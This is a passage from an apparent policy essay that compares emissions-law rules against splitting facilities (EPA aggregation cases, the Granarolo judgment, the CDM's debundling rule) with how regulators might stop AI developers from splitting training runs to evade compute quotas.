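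EPA's earlier decisions show that a functional test can group facilities that are far apart. The agency had treated a mine and a plant 35 to 40 miles apart as one source because a pipeline joined them, but it treated two fuel terminals 0.9 miles apart as separate because they did not work together. The oil industry's lobby group argued that a test based on connections would have no natural limit, since pipelines connect nearly all gas facilities.

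EPA had also rejected this idea when it wrote the three-part test in 1980. It decided that asking whether activities were functionally related would be "highly subjective" and would require endless detailed analysis. The Summit dispute bore that out, taking nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls from the company's first request to the agency's decision.

Judge Moore, who dissented, thought the majority had misread the agency. In her view, EPA used function to judge how much distance was too much, since "near" has no fixed length, and not as a substitute for distance. She also pointed out that the wells had a dedicated pipeline and no other purpose. Her reply is fair and probably better describes how people use the word, but it would still have left a company unable to work out in advance whether it needed a permit.

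EPA later reduced the uncertainty for oil and gas operations by writing a distance into its rules. Since 2016, operations count as adjacent if they are on the same site, or if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. Anyone can check the distance, and the shared equipment condition adds a modest test of whether the operations function together.

Nobody had split Summit's operation to avoid a permit, and gas producers often have little choice about where to drill. The result still matters to people who plan such projects because, as Bumpers and Williams observe in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on EPA Oil and Gas Source Aggregation*, permit requirements often determine whether a gas plant or compressor station is feasible.

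The dispute over "common control" concerned Meadowbrook, a company that planned to turn gas from a neighboring Pennsylvania landfill into fuel. A different firm owned the landfill, and Meadowbrook expected to buy all of its gas. Neither firm owned any part of the other.

EPA used to weigh many factors, including whether two businesses shared workers, managers, administration, equipment, by-products or pollution controls, and whether one depended on the other. It sometimes found common control just because two firms could influence each other's output. Under that approach, the landfill and the fuel plant might have counted as one source, although the agency could also have used the same factors to reach the opposite answer.

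EPA (2018) narrowed the test. Influence over another firm no longer counted as control, which now meant the power to dictate decisions that affect whether air-pollution rules apply to that firm or whether it complies with them. A firm that has to accept all of a supplier's output isn't under the supplier's control if it can still decide how to run its own equipment. The landfill could burn off its gas without Meadowbrook, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers, so Pennsylvania could treat the two as separate.

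The agency's main reason was that the long list of factors could lead to inconsistent and impractical decisions. It also thought the results could be unfair, because when two independent firms share a permit, an official at one has to certify that the other complies. The official has no access to the other firm's machines or records, and may be liable if the certification is wrong. EPA added in a footnote that nobody should use the new reading to divide a source artificially. The letter does not bind the states, which decide most of these cases under their own approved programmes.

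The letter and the Granarolo judgment take much the same position on contracts. The regulator may not treat a firm's long or exclusive arrangement to buy another firm's output as control. This is reasonable for energy supply, where the buyer mainly wants gas or electricity and has no reason to care which plant produces the emissions. But a firm that buys another firm's model weights gets the benefit of all the training behind them, and a compute quota limits that benefit.

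### The UN's debundling rule

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects that cut emissions in developing countries earn credits to sell to richer ones. Small projects could use simplified procedures that required less paperwork per credit. The limit for renewable energy was 15 MW, so the developer of a 45 MW wind farm had a reason to register it as three 15 MW farms.

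The scheme also wanted to help small projects, many of which could only afford the process by applying as a group. A working-group paper published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, describes the aim as making this easier while "closing the door on gaming". The rule against splitting came to be known as debundling. According to the Clean Development Mechanism's *Assessment of debundling for small-scale project activities*, a proposed small project counts as part of a larger one if there is another small project, already registered or applying, that meets four conditions:

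1. It has the same project participants.
2. It is in the same project category and uses the same technology or measure.
3. It was registered within the previous two years.
4. Its boundary is within 1 km of the new project's boundary at the closest point.

If all four hold, the new project has to use the regular procedures, unless the two projects together stay below the small-project limit. It can still earn credits under the regular procedures, so a mistaken finding adds time and fees for the developer but doesn't stop the project.

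Anyone with a map, a calendar and the list of participants can apply these conditions, but it is also easy to see how to avoid them. A second wind farm passes if it is 1.1 km from the first, or if the developer registers it 25 months later. The size exception also has a weakness if we read it literally, because it counts the new project together with only "the previous" one. Three 7 MW plants on one site total 21 MW, but any two of them total only 14 MW.

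Later guidance changed the conditions where they gave poor results. It dropped the distance condition for transport projects, because vehicles move. Renewable-energy projects within 1 km of each other that serve the same energy user count together even if they are in different categories, so a developer can't count a solar plant separately from a nearby biomass plant that supplies the same factory. Projects made up of many independent units, such as household biogas digesters, need no check for splitting if each unit is at most 1% of the small-project limit and the units are in many places.

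Each change raised new questions. One, from a UNFCCC presentation, is whether the same-user rule applies when only part of a project produces renewable energy, for example when the project captures methane from waste and burns it for electricity. Somebody still has to interpret a fixed checklist, though the arguments are smaller than the one over Summit's wells.

### How to measure splitting

Granarolo, Summit and Meadowbrook are individual disputes, so they don't show how common splitting is. To find out, researchers usually look for bunching, an unusually large number of plants just below a threshold. They sort plants into narrow size bands, fit a smooth curve to the number of plants in each band well away from the threshold, and compare the curve with the actual numbers near it. If the curve predicts 40 plants between 19 and 20 MW and there are 100, the excess is 60 (again, invented figures).

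Splitting may account for only part of the excess. Some owners may have built a smaller plant than they wanted, and others may have bought a 19 MW boiler because it is a standard size. To isolate splitting, the researcher would have to check how many of the 60 share a site with another plant, and whether the bunching appeared only after the rule took effect.

The method would work for an AI reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP but not for a quota of the same size. A quota is a ceiling, so every licensee that wants more compute will finish the year just below it, whether or not it is splitting. A better sign of splitting would be a group of new licensees that use almost their whole quota in their first year, especially if they have no customers and release no models.

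### When two training runs should count as one

If a quota adds up all of a licensee's compute, regulators need to define a training run only when several licensees may be building one model. For that definition, they could take three questions from the American test and a fourth, about timing, from the debundling rule.

Physical distance is the easiest test to apply but the least useful. The five firms in the running example could train one model from five countries, while two unrelated laboratories may rent machines in the same hall. The nearest equivalent of adjacency is an exchange of weights or training updates. Checking for such an exchange is a functional test of the kind EPA called subjective in 1980, but it would be more precise for models than it was for gas wells. Factories can depend on each other to any degree, but a firm either started from another firm's checkpoint or did not,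 and a digital fingerprint of the weights can establish whether it did.

Compute quotas have no useful counterpart to the industry codes. A regulator could separate language models from weather models, for example, but the developers near a quota mostly build general-purpose models, which would all fall into one group. Finer categories would also let firms choose their own label, just as a second firm in a relay would call its share of the work fine-tuning.

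EPA's 2018 letter is helpful in one respect, because it bases common control only on power over the decisions that matter to the rule. Under a compute quota, those are the decisions to start or stop a run, to choose its data and size, and to hand over the weights. A shared landlord or payroll company would be irrelevant. But the letter defines control too narrowly to catch a relay. If the second firm may decide how to train and has only promised to sell the resulting weights to a third, nobody dictates its decisions. A compute regulator would do better to treat the factors on EPA's older list, which include shared staff, shared equipment and dependency between firms, as grounds for suspicion that the firms can rebut.

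The table adapts that list to AI development. Only material that the firms have not published should count as shared, because almost every developer uses the same public datasets and open-source software, much as almost every gas well has a pipeline.

| What the firms share | Evidence | Possible innocent reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or training updates | Fingerprints, transfer records | An open joint project | Count the runs together |
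| Training data | Purchase records, dataset fingerprints | The same data supplier | Grounds for a presumption |
| Research staff | Payroll, access logs | A contractor or a change of job | Grounds for a presumption |
| Training code | Repository records | Licensed software | Grounds for a presumption |

A drafter might require two of the last three before presuming that the runs belong together, and let the firms rebut the presumption. Two laboratories that use the same private data and the same engineers would then have to explain why, while two that merely buy the same textbook collection would not. The number required is a matter of judgement, and a regulator should test it on the records of developers known to be independent before using it to stop anyone's training.

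The debundling rule's two-year window would suit compute quotas surprisingly well. A firm could wait for any window to close before passing on a model's weights, but the weights lose value as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, which is at the slow end of published estimates, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. A firm that waited would therefore add only roughly a tenth to its own quota. A six-month window would leave more than half the value intact.

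### Where the translation fails

The Granarolo test gives the wrong answer for most ways of splitting a run. The Court asked whether the heating plant could carry on if the cogeneration unit stopped. In the newest version of DiLoCo, the other sites carry on when one fails, so five firms that train one model this way would have five separate installations by the Court's standard. The test also fails for merging, because each specialist trains without the others. In a relay, the second firm needs the first firm's work to start, but the first can finish alone, so the answer depends on which firm the regulator asks about.

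Engineers deliberately design distributed training to survive the loss of a site, so a test of indispensability becomes weaker as the technology improves. The CDM's same-user rule is a better template because it depends on where two power plants' energy goes, not on whether the plants need each other. For training, the equivalent test is whether both runs contribute to the same model, or to a service that regularly combines two models' answers. This covers the relay, the DiLoCo run and the merge, as well as a group in which one firm does the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning, however differently they describe their work.

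Distillation fits less well, since the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. A teacher's private answers would count as shared training data in the table, which is only one ground for a presumption. The regulator would still need to examine the terms on which the teacher's owner supplied the answers.

Timing is also a problem. A power plant stays in place, so a regulator can inspect its pipes before deciding. Specialist models that start from a public model may have no visible connection until somebody merges them, and by then the firms have used the compute. The regulator could require the merging firm to first declare every parent model and show that their total compute is within the limit. This would rule out lawful merges above the limit, but the firms would still have the specialist models and could merge them in secret.

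Decisions also have to be much faster than they were in Michigan. The Summit dispute took five years, long enough for the firms in the relay to complete more than twenty of their 73-day legs. A licensee planning a large run should be able to disclose its links to other developers and get a ruling within weeks. It could rely on that ruling if it had disclosed everything. If it had left out a transfer of weights, the omission would itself be a breach, whatever the regulator later decided about the runs.

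EPA's concern about shared liability also applies to AI firms. When a regulator adds two firms' runs together, neither firm can honestly certify the other's compute, so each should certify only its own and the regulator should calculate the total. The law also has to specify who must stop when the total reaches the limit. Otherwise five firms that each used 10^26 FLOP could all correctly claim to have stayed within their own quotas. A simple rule would forbid any licensee from training a model further once the linked runs have used 10^26 FLOP in total, so that any firm that continued would be responsible.

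Small contributors need an exemption, and the CDM's approach would suit a compute quota better than the EU's. If a quota ignored every run below 1% of the limit, as the EU ignores boilers under 3 MW, 500 runs of just under 10^24 FLOP could go into one model without any of them being counted. The CDM exempts tiny units only if they are independent of one another. A compute rule could likewise exempt a small run that produces its own model, and withdraw the exemption if the result goes into a larger one. The five hospitals in the earlier merging example would then have to report their work, but it would add almost nothing to the shared model's total.

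The three independent laboratories that openly pool their quotas would meet almost any functional test, because they exchange weights and build one model. Emissions law has no real equivalent of this case. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever chimney it leaves, so an environmental regulator can add up the emissions from several chimneys without considering whether their owners are rivals. A compute regulator can ignore rivalry between laboratories only if its quota is meant to limit the size of models.
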